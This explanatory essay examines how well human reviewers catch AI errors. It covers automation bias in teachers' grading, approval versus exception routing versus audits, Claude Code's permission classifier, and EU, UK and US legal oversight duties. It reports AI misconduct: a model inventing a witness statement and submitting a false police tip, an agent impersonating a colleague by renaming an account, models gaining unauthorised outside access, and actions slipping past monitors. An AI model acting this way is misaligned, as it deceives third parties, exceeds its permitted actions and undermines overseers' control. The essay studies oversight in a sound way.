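*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether disclosing that a machine wrote the text makes reviewers more careful, using 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise in a subject they taught, a list that marked each of its five answers as correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. They then entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

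The proposed grade was always wrong. For some teachers, four of the five answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the proposal was too harsh. For the others, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the proposal was too lenient. The researchers also randomly labeled the proposal as coming from either a human colleague or an AI grading system. They measured how far each teacher's final grade was from the fair one.

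| Proposed grade | Average distance from the fair grade, colleague's label | Average distance, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers corrected overly harsh grades less when they believed the grades came from an AI rather than a colleague. The difference was 0.30 points after adjustment for teachers' subjects, counties and personal characteristics, or 22% of the average correction when the grade was attributed to a colleague. The unadjusted difference was 0.20 points, or about 14%. The label made no significant difference for lenient grades, although the confidence interval was wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. An analysis of both groups together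 did find that the label's effect depended on whether the grade was too harsh or too lenient.

This experiment comes close to separating automation bias from the ordinary effect of wrong information, since the same wrong advice appeared under two labels. The label accounted for the smaller part of teachers' error. A teacher who left the harsh grade of 5 unchanged would be 3 points from the fair grade, and teachers were 1.4 points away on average even when the 5 supposedly came from a colleague. They did worse on lenient grades under both labels. No group graded the work without a proposed grade, so it is unclear how much of this distance came from the proposal and how much from teachers' own ways of marking.

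The teachers were generally sceptical about AI, but this did not protect them from the label's effect. On a scale from −5 to +5, they averaged −1.0 for willingness to let AI grade and −1.3 for its ethical acceptability. The label's effect on harsh grades was clear among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those who rated their technological skills highly, but not among the others. The differences between these groups are uncertain, but they give an employer little reason to assume that staff who are comfortable with technology will be the best reviewers.

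Goulas and colleagues attribute the result to perceived competence, arguing that a strict grade makes an AI grader seem capable and accountable, so teachers leave the grade unchanged. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. Teachers rated the grader only after choosing their own grade, so they may have chosen ratings partly to justify that grade. They also rated the human grader's ability higher than the AI's for both harsh and lenient grades, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the AI label made the harsh grader seem more competent.

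The task was easier than real marking because teachers had a list of correct and incorrect answers, from which they could work out the fair grade by simple arithmetic and find the error. But no student's result depended on their answer, and half of the participants finished the whole survey in about seven minutes or less. In a real essay, the error would be harder to see, but the teacher might take more care.

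Transparency rules may require a machine label for the benefit of a text's recipients, but the Greek results give no reason to expect the label to help reviewers find more errors. The label identifies the source of the grade but not what the teacher should check. If the software had required teachers to count the correct answers before seeing the proposed 5, they would have had a specific task. The software could then have shown that four correct answers are worth 8, whoever had proposed the grade.

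## When review happens: before release, on exception or afterwards

The amount of harm a reviewer prevents can depend heavily on when they see the output, even if their detection rate stays the same. A teacher who notices a wrong grade before the student sees it can change it. If the teacher notices a month later, the student may already have dropped the subject.

| | Approval of every output | Review of flagged outputs | Audit of a sample after release |
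|---|---|---|---|
| What brings in the person | Every output waits for approval | A score, a rule or an alarm | A schedule, a random draw or a complaint |
| What the person sees | The finished output or one proposed action | The flagged outputs, ideally with the reason for the flag | The output, its log and sometimes its consequences |
| How long an error can stand | No time if the reviewer catches it | No time if the software holds it and the reviewer catches it; an unflagged error stands until someone happens to notice | At least until the audit, and possibly forever if it is outside the sample |
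| Whether anyone can undo it | A caught error has had no effect yet | A caught error has had no effect yet, if the software held the output | Only if the effect is reversible |

Audits are most useful against errors that recur. If an auditor checks a fraction c of outputs and detects a fraction d of the errors in them, the auditor catches each wrong output with probability c × d. The first catch comes, on average, at wrong output number 1/(c × d), which is the 167th if coverage is 2% and detection is 30%. The organisation can then correct the prompt and look for the other 166, but people may already have acted on them. A reviewer who checks every output before release, with the same detection rate, makes the first catch after about three errors on average.

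### How exception routing works

Exception routing is review by exception based on a score, such as the model's stated confidence or a second model's rating. Outputs that score below a threshold go to a person. If s is the share of wrong outputs that fall below the threshold, then

residual errors = N × p × (1 − s × d)

This is the earlier formula with s in place of coverage. If the score contains no information about errors, s equals the share of outputs that people read, and routing does no better than random selection. With a good score, s is much larger than that share.

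Suppose a model writes 1,000 letters, 50 of them wrong, and states its confidence in each:

| Stated confidence | Letters | Wrong letters |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100 | 20 |
| 70% to 90% | 200 | 12 |
| Above 90% | 700 | 18 |

With the threshold at 70%, the reviewer reads 100 letters, including 20 of the 50 wrong ones. Raising it to 90% triples the reading to 300 letters, including 32 of the wrong ones. A reviewer who detects 60% of errors would catch 12 at the lower threshold and about 19 at the higher one. The other 18 wrong letters have confidence scores too high to be sent for review at either threshold.

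The organisation can find out that such errors exist by also reading a random 5% of the confident letters. Those 35 letters would contain 0.9 errors on average, and in about 40% of batches they would contain none. Over many batches, the organisation can estimate roughly how common confident errors are, but it stops very few of them this way.

The confidence score also has to work for the specific task. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, tested an open-weight model that scored 92.7% across all its workflows but 31.9% on reconciliation, which means checking whether financial records agree. A threshold based on the pooled results could let many bad reconciliations through. A firm could instead send every reconciliation to a person, whatever the model's confidence. The paper also notes that outputs can't be sorted by confidence if the tool doesn't state any.

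*READY or Not* gives a procedure for choosing the threshold. In its example, agents answered questions about patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence level. The researchers used one set of cases to find the cheapest threshold that met a reliability target, then tested it unchanged on new cases.

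One study tested 16 systems on 750 cases. Without human review, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. In a hospital with 1,000 such audits, clinicians would have to read 96 more cases with GPT-5.4 than with Sonnet 5. This is probably because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

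The researchers assumed, rather than measured, how well the human reviewers would do. If real clinicians catch fewer errors than assumed, a system that qualified under that assumption will miss its target. The target is also low, since a system can meet it and still get almost a quarter of cases wrong. Confidence may work less well elsewhere, as in Shi and colleagues' tests, where routing between people and models did not beat the better of the two alone.

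### What deployed systems do

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners about 86 agent systems in production or pilot use and interviewed 20 development teams. In the survey, 68% of systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. The paper also reports that 74% depend mainly on human evaluation.

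The 74% figure has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points because only 31 respondents answered the question. They could choose several methods, and 52% said they used a language model as a judge. Human evaluation includes both experts who check outputs during development and people who approve them in daily use. The survey therefore shows that people are widely involved, but not how many systems require approval for every output or how many errors the reviewers catch.

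Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge combined it with human review. The judge scored its confidence in each response, and the team sent low-confidence cases to experts and randomly sampled the others. Some teams also limited what an agent could do. One agent could write bug reports for engineers but could not change the live system, so an error in a report would do no damage until an engineer acted on it.

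Many of these systems can wait for a person to review their output. Two thirds of respondents to a question about speed said their systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and some interviewed teams processed requests overnight. Errors can take much longer to show up through their consequences. One team, whose agent handled insurance approvals, got feedback only through later financial losses or delays for patients.

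Pan and colleagues collected these data between April and November 2025, partly through their own professional networks. Agents can now work for much longer than they could then, and some developers have moved away from frequent human approval.

### Repeated approval requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a later Anthropic post, puts the figure at 97%.

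Even careful users can have a high approval rate. If 1% of commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 99%. To measure how often users catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor, which replaced one permission request in each tester's coding session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. An automatic classifier, which Anthropic now uses in place of most permission requests, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

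Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Repetition is the obvious explanation for the drop, but the testers who got that far may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers blocked six of them. They would have blocked about 16 if their misses had been independent of the classifier's.

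The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in an agent that interrupts less. But the August post reports that 62% of ordinary users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Frequent requests can therefore lead users to review fewer actions, as well as to miss more problems in the actions they do review.

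Users behave differently when Claude Code shows them a plan for the whole task, and reject 39% of plans. Many of these rejections may happen because users changed their minds, not because the plan was wrong, so 39% is not a detection rate. It still suggests that people use more judgement when reviewing one meaningful proposal than a long series of small ones.

Reviewing the plan also happens closer to where many errors begin. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed agent runs. The original error typically occurred about 18% of the way through a run. In 56 runs, it was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop. In 72% of runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, but the agents rarely acted on it. A person who reads only the final answer sees neither the original error nor this evidence. Wang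 and colleagues estimate that human review could have reached the error in 33% of the runs, compared with 74% for an independent judge that read the unused evidence. A language model made these assessments from the logs, and nobody reran the tasks with the extra checks.

Claude Code's auto mode applies exception routing to actions. File searches go ahead without a check, and so do edits inside the project folder, because users can review and reverse them. A fast filter examines the remaining actions, and a slower check reconsiders the ones it flags. Anthropic measured how the second check changed the results:

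| Check | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Fast filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, and the second from only 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. The slower check removes most of the interruptions but lets through more of the dangerous actions.

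The software calls in the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. This alerts the user to an agent that is repeatedly blocked, but not to a dangerous action that the classifier allowed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented, a confident error like those in the letter example.

Amazon Security vice-president Eric Brandwine has also criticised repeated approval. In a June 2026 interview with The Register, *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*, he said that a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard", because people are inconsistent too. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) quotes his prediction that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions will start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He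 compares them to emergency room staff who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones. Amazon's alternative combines narrow permissions, automatic limits and logs that record which agent acted for which person.

Brandwine offers expert judgement without measurements, but the decline among Anthropic's testers is consistent with it. Hembree points out that Amazon, too, would benefit commercially if customers could run agents without waiting for people.

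Amazon still uses human approval. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, it added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted code changes after a series of outages. Amazon said that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent drew from an outdated internal page. The security blog of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also recommends that a person approve code changes before they reach live systems. This is consistent with Brandwine's advice to use approval sparingly, where it is absolutely needed, because the engineer reviews one finished change instead of answering many requests while the agent writes it.

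### Saving approval for actions nobody can undo

If approval takes A minutes, a share p of actions is bad, the reviewer stops a share d of those, and each bad action costs L minutes to put right, then approval saves time when

p × d × L > A

Suppose approval takes two minutes and the reviewer stops 17% of bad actions, as the testers did early in a session. If a bad action wastes 100 hours of work, approval saves time when more than about one action in 500 is bad. If someone can undo the action in 20 minutes, approval saves time only when more than 59% of actions are bad. For most reversible actions, it makes more sense to let the agent proceed and undo the occasional mistake afterwards.

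Asking reviewers to approve harmless actions also makes their review of important ones less effective. If habit reduces their detection rate from 17% to 5%, requiring approval for the high-stakes action is worthwhile only when more than one in 150 of those actions is bad.

Some actions look easier to reverse than they are. Software can restore an agent to an earlier state, but this does not undo an email or payment already sent, and the restored agent may send the payment again. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for a file location. The agent renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting for an answer. Resetting the agent would not have restored the account's name.

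Approval is therefore most valuable just before an action affects something outside the organisation's control, such as a payment, a public post or a message to the authorities. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. But the experiment with paid testers did not measure how well people handle rare requests that come with a full explanation. The main reason to keep approval on these actions is the harm a single error can do. At a detection rate of 17%, reviewers would still let through about five out of six bad actions, so the request should at least show exactly what will happen and who will be affected. For the most serious actions, an organisation could also require a second person's approval or a waiting period.

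### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model was running an automated test in which it had to make up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page had a form for tips about the killing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area. The page did not describe a suspect.

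Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. However, Anthropic wrote in its report that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. Detection took 72 days, and reporting took another nine. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

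The error did little damage because the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic reports in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. But Anthropic could not have counted on the spam filter. If detectives had followed up on the tip in July, nobody could have restored their lost time or undone the harm to a wrongly suspected person.

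Approval before submission could have stopped the tip. A reviewer who saw the form and the text would have needed no special expertise to recognise an invented witness statement. The test was automated, so the run would have had to wait for a reviewer, but a delay of a few hours would have done little harm.

Exception routing could have stopped the tip only with the right trigger. A rule that held every form addressed to an outside organisation would have worked. A rule based on the model's instructions would probably have let it through, because the instructions did not forbid forms. A confidence threshold would have helped only if the model had expressed doubt about the submission.

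An audit could only have found the tip after the website had received it. Random sampling is also likely to miss a single event, since an audit of 1% of runs would have had a 1% chance of including this one. Even if the error rate is very low by the rule of three, one serious incident is still possible. A daily search of the logs for submitted forms would have been much more likely to find the tip and could have cut the 72 days to one.

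Even a large search can miss incidents if it leaves out some records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The scan left out some transcripts of tests with internet access. Anthropic came across these in August while gathering files for an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident in them, from January.

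Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed about 153,000 hours. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four is encouraging, but a search that detects only half of such incidents would also find all four about 6% of the time.

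For some kinds of behaviour, Anthropic no longer relies on reading logs later. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier might not have stopped the false tip, because the test was supposed to use live websites. After the Philadelphia case, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

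## What laws and institutional rules require of the reviewer

Anthropic chose its own controls after the false tip in Philadelphia. In many other settings, a law, a court or a professional community decides what the reviewer must do.

A law or institutional rule can require a person's presence, a procedure or a measured result. If a rule requires only that a bank employee approve every loan refusal, the bank can comply by having someone click a button. A rule that requires a procedure might also make the employee read the applicant's file first. A rule that requires a measured result might make employees find a stated share of planted errors. Only this last kind would let an applicant know how likely the bank is to notice a mistake.

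### The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes oversight duties only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses claims for public benefits. The duties apply to providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and to deployers, the organisations that use it.

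*Article 13*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires the provider to supply instructions for use. These must state the accuracy that the provider found in testing and that users can expect, any foreseeable circumstances that could change it and, when appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of people. This makes boundary disclosure a legal requirement. But the accuracy figure describes the system alone, and the provider does not have to report how many of its errors reviewers catch.

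*Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider can build oversight measures into the software or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

The same article requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, a possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output. This requirement is weak because people can know about a bias and still have it. In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, flawed advice lowered the scores even of physicians trained to evaluate a model's output.

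Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law's division of responsibility does not match the causes of automation bias. For example, a provider controls the interface, but the deployer decides how many cases a reviewer must finish in a day. Laux and Ruschemeier want technical standards to draw on current research about how people work with AI.

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if there is reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer may organise its staff as it likes, and the article sets no maximum caseload or minimum time per case.

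The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately. Legislators can waive this for policing, migration and border control if they consider it disproportionate. The Act sets the number of checks but doesn't require anyone to test whether the two people make the same mistakes.

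None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could therefore use a recruitment tool launched in early 2027 for years without meeting Article 14. The regulation also replaced a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to take measures that support their learning.

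Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. The law presumes that a company complies if it follows these standards. A standard on oversight could require providers to test reviewers with planted errors, which would provide a measure of whether oversight works "effectively", the word used in Article 14.

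### Language model uses outside these duties

Many of the uses described in earlier sections are not on the Annex III list, including coding agents and a lawyer's use of a chatbot to write a brief. A tool that drafts replies to patients is not listed either, although it could fall under the product rules if it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment. Software that grades students' work is listed.

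A provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a human reviewer. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which human involvement does not change. The guidelines are a draft, and even the final version will not bind the courts.

The Act exempts some listed systems that have little influence on the decision. A system can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already completed, detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or prepares for an assessment. No exemption applies if the system profiles people, which means evaluating personal characteristics such as their reliability or performance at work.

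In the Commission's example of a caseworker deciding a benefits claim, a system that supplies the relevant legal provisions can count as preparatory, but one that recommends an outcome cannot, even if the caseworker is free to reject the recommendation.

The Commission draws similar lines for courts in *Administration of justice and democratic processes*. A system that drafts the reasoning of a judgment is high-risk, while one that transcribes a hearing is not, even though an inaccurate transcript could affect someone's rights. A transcription system may become high-risk if it also summarises the key arguments. This distinction roughly matches the evidence that reviewers are better at correcting transcripts than at finding omissions in summaries. Tools that search and summarise a public case-law database are also not high-risk. CCBE (2025), which represents Europe's bars and law societies,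 had asked the Commission to treat a borderline court use as high-risk because judges might approve the result without checking it properly, and listed invented case citations among the dangers.

General-purpose chatbots can also be classed as high-risk. The European Commission's draft guidelines count a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The Commission says that excluding such uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising promotes them.

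Outside the high-risk rules, human review can exempt a publisher from disclosing that a text is AI-generated. Since August 2026, organisations have had to disclose this when the text concerns matters of public interest, but the European Commission describes the duty as covering text published without human review or editorial control. A news site can therefore leave AI-generated text unlabelled if an editor takes responsibility for it, and no one has to measure what the editor catches.

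### When human involvement is meaningful

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based *solely* on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Organisations may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Where organisations rely on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

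Because of the word "solely", a company could avoid Article 22 without changing any decisions if one click counted as human involvement. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 therefore require more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

The EU Court of Justice dealt with a related gap in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and sent the score to banks. It argued that the banks made the decisions, but the referring German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

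Under the judgment, what determines a refusal matters more than who signs it, and the company that produces the score is answerable. The same reasoning could apply to a language model's recommendation that officials nearly always follow, but the case concerned a numerical score, and courts would have to decide how far it extends. The EU is also considering changes to the GDPR. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported that these were still under negotiation after the AI amendments had become law.

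The United Kingdom put the test into legislation with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act also lets organisations make solely automated decisions without one of the GDPR's three grounds, unless the decisions involve sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about significant decisions, let people comment on and contest them, and provide human intervention on request. An organisation whose human review turns out to be a formality therefore faces less legal risk than it would under the EU rules.

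The UK Information Commissioner's Office described meaningful review in its guidance on AI and data protection, written under the earlier law. Under this guidance, reviewers should weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, the Office may treat the decisions as solely automated.

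A high rate of agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how often the system is wrong. Suppose that 5% of recommendations are wrong and a caseworker detects 30% of the errors. If the caseworker overrules only the errors they detect, the chance of no overrides in 300 cases is (1 − 0.05 × 0.3)^300, or about 1%. Having no overrides would therefore be good evidence that the caseworker was detecting fewer than 30% of the errors. If only 0.5% of recommendations were wrong, a caseworker who detected 30% of the errors would have no overrides 64% of the time.

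Overrides don't prove good review either, since a reviewer might be rejecting correct recommendations. Better evidence would include a judgement recorded before the reviewer saw the recommendation, a record of which documents they opened, and reasons that refer to facts missing from the machine's output. An organisation could also show that managers let overrides stand, which did not always happen in Poland's employment offices. The most direct evidence is a test with planted errors, which would show a regulator how many the reviewers found, so the regulator would not have to infer from their job description that they were paying attention.

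### Lawyers who sign machine-written filings

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who presents a document to a US federal court certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe its legal arguments have a basis in law and its factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to. The rule predates language models, but it applies equally to a lawyer who submits a chatbot's text. Courts have interpreted the duty to include reading the cited decisions, so the lawyer cannot blame the software for an invented case.

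The court can fine the lawyer or impose other sanctions, and it normally holds the law firm jointly responsible. An opponent who wants sanctions under Rule 11 must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the document. The court can also act on its own initiative.

Some judges have added certification orders. In 2023, Judge Brantley Starr in Texas required lawyers to certify either that no generative AI would draft any part of their filings or that a person would check any AI-drafted language against print reporters or traditional legal databases. Such an order reminds lawyers to check at a useful moment, specifies an acceptable method and makes it harder to plead ignorance, but it does not ensure that they do the work. The Fifth Circuit decided against adopting its own certification rule in 2024, and its general rules were enough to deal with the false quotations in the 2026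 case described earlier.

### Rules that test the author's understanding

Anyone can send code to an open-source software project, and volunteers must review it. LLVM, which builds tools for translating source code into working programs, addressed this problem in *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, a proposal its contributors discussed publicly. It lets contributors use any tool, but they must read and review everything a model writes before asking others to look at it. They remain the authors, must label substantial machine-written content, and should be able to answer questions about their work.

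The proposal calls a contribution "extractive" if the work of reviewing it outweighs its benefit to the project. A maintainer who receives one can send a standard reply and stop engaging until the contributor improves it. The policy also bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval.

A reviewer can expose a contributor who has not read the code by asking questions about it. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, for example, a reviewer might have asked what the billing function did with refunds. But one participant in the LLVM discussion pointed out that contributors could pass such questions to the model and post its answers. Another suggested exceptions for narrow maintenance tools after a trial period in which people checked every proposed change. Permission would then depend on the tool's record, which is closer to a measured result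 than the contributor's promise to review.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each submission to have a video in which an author explains the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but each can make no more than five submissions, which are public and carry their names.

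A video is easy to require of everyone, and an author who doesn't understand a proof may struggle to explain it. But the author can rehearse a script, possibly one that a model wrote, and nobody can interrupt to ask about the difficult step. Both rules test understanding better than a signature does, but a person can understand a piece of work and still miss an error in it:

| Rule | What it demands | How a person could comply and still miss an error |
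|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | A measured result for the system, but not for the reviewer | The provider reports the system's accuracy, and nobody tests the reviewers |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Presence and procedures | A trained overseer with the power to refuse accepts a plausible mistake |
| GDPR Article 22 and the UK test | Presence with real influence on the decision | The reviewer considers the whole file but misreads it as the model did |
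| Rule 11 | A procedure, namely reasonable inquiry | The lawyer reads every cited case but overlooks an argument the draft left out |
| Certification orders | A procedure and a signed statement | The lawyer checks the AI-drafted passages but not what they omit |
| LLVM's proposal | A procedure, with questions as a test | The contributor can explain the code but has forgotten a requirement |
| STOC's video | A procedure | The author explains the proof clearly without noticing a gap |

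None of these rules sets a minimum detection rate.

### Green's and Elish's objections

Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, argues that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some prohibited or restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials could depart from the algorithm, and others required meaningful human input. All assumed that people could identify and correct an algorithm's mistakes. Green reviewed the experimental evidence and concluded that people mostly cannot do this reliably.

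The policies do harm by making it acceptable to use flawed algorithms. An agency that would struggle to defend such an algorithm without human review can point to the official who has the last word. The agency then uses the algorithm, the official misses most of the errors, and the public believes that a safeguard is in place. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, similarly complained that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

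The planted-error studies support Green's premise for many tasks but not all. Reviewers removed most of the significant errors from dictated notes, so a general claim that people cannot oversee machines is too strong. Much of Green's evidence also concerns risk scores, which give a reviewer less to check than a text with sources. Green's argument applies best where a policy assumes that review works but has no evidence from the task at hand.

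In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist of technology, describes how the human operator nearest to a failure takes the blame for it, which protects the technological system. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators relied on a panel light that showed that a valve had received the signal to close, not whether it had closed. Public accounts nevertheless concentrated on the operators' errors.

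A reviewer of machine-written text can be in the same position. If the software does not report that it failed to open a file, the clinician who signs the letter may be blamed for an omission they could not see. The problem is greater for a caseworker whose employer chose the system and set the daily quota than for a lawyer who chose to use a chatbot, could have looked up every case and decided when to file. The AI Act partly avoids this problem by placing its duties on providers and deployers, although an employer can still discipline the individual reviewer.

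### Whether liability or proof answers them

One reply is that blame is useful because it gives reviewers a reason to check. How strong that reason is depends on the chance of being caught. If a filing contains an error with probability p, a check would find it with probability d, someone else would notice an uncorrected error with probability n, and being caught costs S, then checking pays for the lawyer when

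p × d × n × S > cost of the check

Suppose that 5% of filings contain an invented case, that a check finds 90% of these, and that courts or opponents notice half of the invented cases that remain in filings. If the sanction is $5,000, the amount a New York judge imposed in *Mata v. Avianca*, checking a filing saves about $113 in expected fines. If the check takes $300 worth of time, the fine alone does not justify it. The total cost of being caught would have to exceed about $13,300, or $66,700 if only 1% of filings contained an invented case. Damage to a lawyer's reputation may well cost that much, but small fines, like bonuses for accuracy, give reviewers less reason to check as errors become rarer.

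Liability also cannot give a reviewer more time. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence that when a promotion reduces the hours patent examiners have for each application, they search less and grant more patents, with lower average validity. The paper's model implies that if review work grows by 30% a year, doubling review capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years. A cap like STOC's addresses the workload directly by limiting how much each author can submit.

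Elish's objection therefore still applies where the person held responsible for an error cannot control the conditions that caused it. Holding the employer responsible would be better, because the employer can reduce the caseload or change the software. Rule 11 partly does this by holding law firms jointly responsible.

The other reply, which Green himself proposes, is to make institutions show that oversight works before they deploy a system. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and give evidence that its planned oversight does what the agency claims. The public and its representatives could then review the case before the agency went ahead.

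An agency that uses a language model to summarise benefit claims could test caseworkers with planted errors under a realistic workload, and compare their results with those of caseworkers who had no summaries. Expense is a poor reason for having no evidence, because the 80 or so readings needed for a rough detection rate would cost little compared with a national system.

Such a test answers much of Green's objection, because an agency could no longer cite a reviewer's presence as proof of safety. But the result can go out of date, since reviewers may become less careful and a new version of the model may make different mistakes. The agency would have to repeat the test during use and stop relying on review if reviewers caught too few mistakes. Even a good result would not settle whether a machine should have a role in deciding the claims, so Green asks the agency to justify that separately.
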